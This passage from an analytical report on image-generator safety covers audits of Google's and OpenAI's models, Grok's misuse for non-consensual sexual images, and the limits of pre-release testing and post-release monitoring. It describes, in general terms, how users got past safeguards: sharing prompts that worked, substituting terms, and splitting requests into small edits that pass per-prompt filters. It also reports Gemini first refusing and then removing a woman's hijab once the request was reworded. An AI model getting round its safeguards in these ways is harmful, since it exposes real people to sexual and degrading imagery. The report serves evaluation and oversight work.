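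NewsGuard's audit mostly measured something Google's card didn't cover, because Google DeepMind doesn't include political falsehood among its six policy areas. The five health claims come closest to contradicting the card, since those areas include medical advice that goes against scientific consensus. A fake broadcast about vaccines isn't quite medical advice, but a viewer could take it that way. Even the results for these claims don't contradict any published number.

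Google forbids users to mislead people with its AI tools, but that rule doesn't make the model refuse any request, and Chomnalez and Rubinson found no stated penalty for breaking it. Google asked to see the images but didn't comment on them.

The audit also showed how an ability that scores well in a quality test can make misuse worse. Google tested the model with web search switched on and promoted its real-world knowledge. When NewsGuard asked for a fake post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, without naming her, the model added her real name. This made the hoax more believable, though the same ability would count as accuracy in an infographic.

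Google could have chosen a stricter rule. Its model produced images for all nine prompts involving public figures, whereas Midjourney, another image generator, blocked requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Such a block also stops cartoons and legitimate illustrations, and Google had reason to worry about refusing too much after the complaints about Gemini in 2024. Still, Google could have said in the card that it had decided to allow realistic fake news reports about politicians.

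### Nude images from newer models

In October 2026, security researchers got recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nude images that the companies' safeguards normally block. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica report, describes the attack as fairly consistent but gives no success rate or model versions. Neither company had detailed its planned response at that point.

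It is also unclear from the summary whether the images showed real people, which matters a great deal for judging the harm. A nude picture breaks the companies' rules even if the adult in it is invented, but one made from a real woman's holiday photograph could also do her lasting damage.

A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that the better version of Images 2.5 showed an unsafe image for only about 0.5% of its sexual test prompts. Both results can be true, even if the researchers attacked that version. OpenAI measured an average across prompts it had already written, while the researchers needed only one method that worked and could then reuse it.

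### Why use differs from the tests

Suppose a developer tests 200 attacks and one gets through, a failure rate of 0.5%. After release, people who want forbidden images drop the attacks that fail and share the one that works. If half of these people use it, about half of the group's attempts will succeed, although the model and its filters haven't changed.

That kind of sharing happened with Grok. The Guardian reported that a PhD student at Trinity College Dublin studied about 500 posts and found users coaching one another on prompts. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents in which users got past Grok's safeguards with substitute terms. A fixed test set would catch only the terms that testers had already thought of, so they need to keep collecting new ones after the launch.

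Many requests for NCII also arrived as a series of small edits, to the clothes, then the pose, then the camera angle. Each edit might pass a filter that checks one prompt at a time. A developer has to test whole conversations to find this pattern, but the figures OpenAI publishes for Images 2.0 and 2.5 count individual images or prompts.

New features can make an earlier result irrelevant. A test of drawing from text doesn't cover a feature that edits strangers' photographs and publishes them in a reply. The number of people trying to make harmful images also changes. Grok's output rose about 14-fold after Musk's post, so the number of harmful images would have risen about 14-fold even if their share had stayed the same. No test of the model could have predicted that rise, but people assessing the product's risks could at least have considered what would happen if using it to undress people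 in photographs became a craze.

Tests don't count some harms because the developer's rules don't mention them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from a picture of a Muslim woman. Gemini first refused, citing consent, but then made an image of her without it when asked to make her look more "western". The newspaper used an AI-generated woman, so nobody was exposed, and one picture can't show how often the models would comply. It ran the test because a French politician had posted a picture of a real woman altered in this way. A grader looking for nudity would mark such a picture as safe because it shows only her hair and arms, but the woman might feel badly violated.

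### What monitoring after release can and can't add

Monitoring can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, and it measures what real people ask for. Bouchaud collected Grok's images without filtering by subject, so the sample included Nazi symbols and Islamic State propaganda as well as sexual pictures. A search only for "bikini" would have missed the symbols and propaganda.

Researchers could measure Grok's output because its account posts in public, but they have no equivalent way to sample the pictures people make privately in ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok's own app, or with open weights on a home computer. The Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The samples of public posts could have included those images only if somebody had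 shared them on X.

A platform can also obstruct the research. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, on sexual images made without consent. In 2023, Musk sued CCDH over an earlier study that had collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok figures. Small research groups may reasonably decide that the risk is too great.

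User complaints are a poor substitute for sampling, because many victims never learn that a picture exists and others complain but get no response. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. None of those reports led to a removal within three weeks, so a company that counted removals would have recorded almost no problem. X acted quickly when the researchers complained about copyright instead.

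Monitoring also comes too late for the first victims. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible. A developer that hosts its model can at least use what it learns from monitoring to protect other people.

Developers are best placed to compare what they expected with what happened, since they have both the test results and the private traffic. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no such comparison, and Google's card for Nano Banana Pro gives no predicted rate. OpenAI did test its CSAM detector on real uploads, but the published result measures how much review work the detector saves, not how much abuse there was.

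Before a launch, a developer could make a simple but useful forecast, such as 10 to 50 violating images per million shown to users, then publish the rate from a random sample three months later. If that rate was 400 per million, either the safeguards failed more often than in the tests or more people made risky requests than the developer expected. The developer could show which by also publishing the share of real requests that resembled its test prompts.
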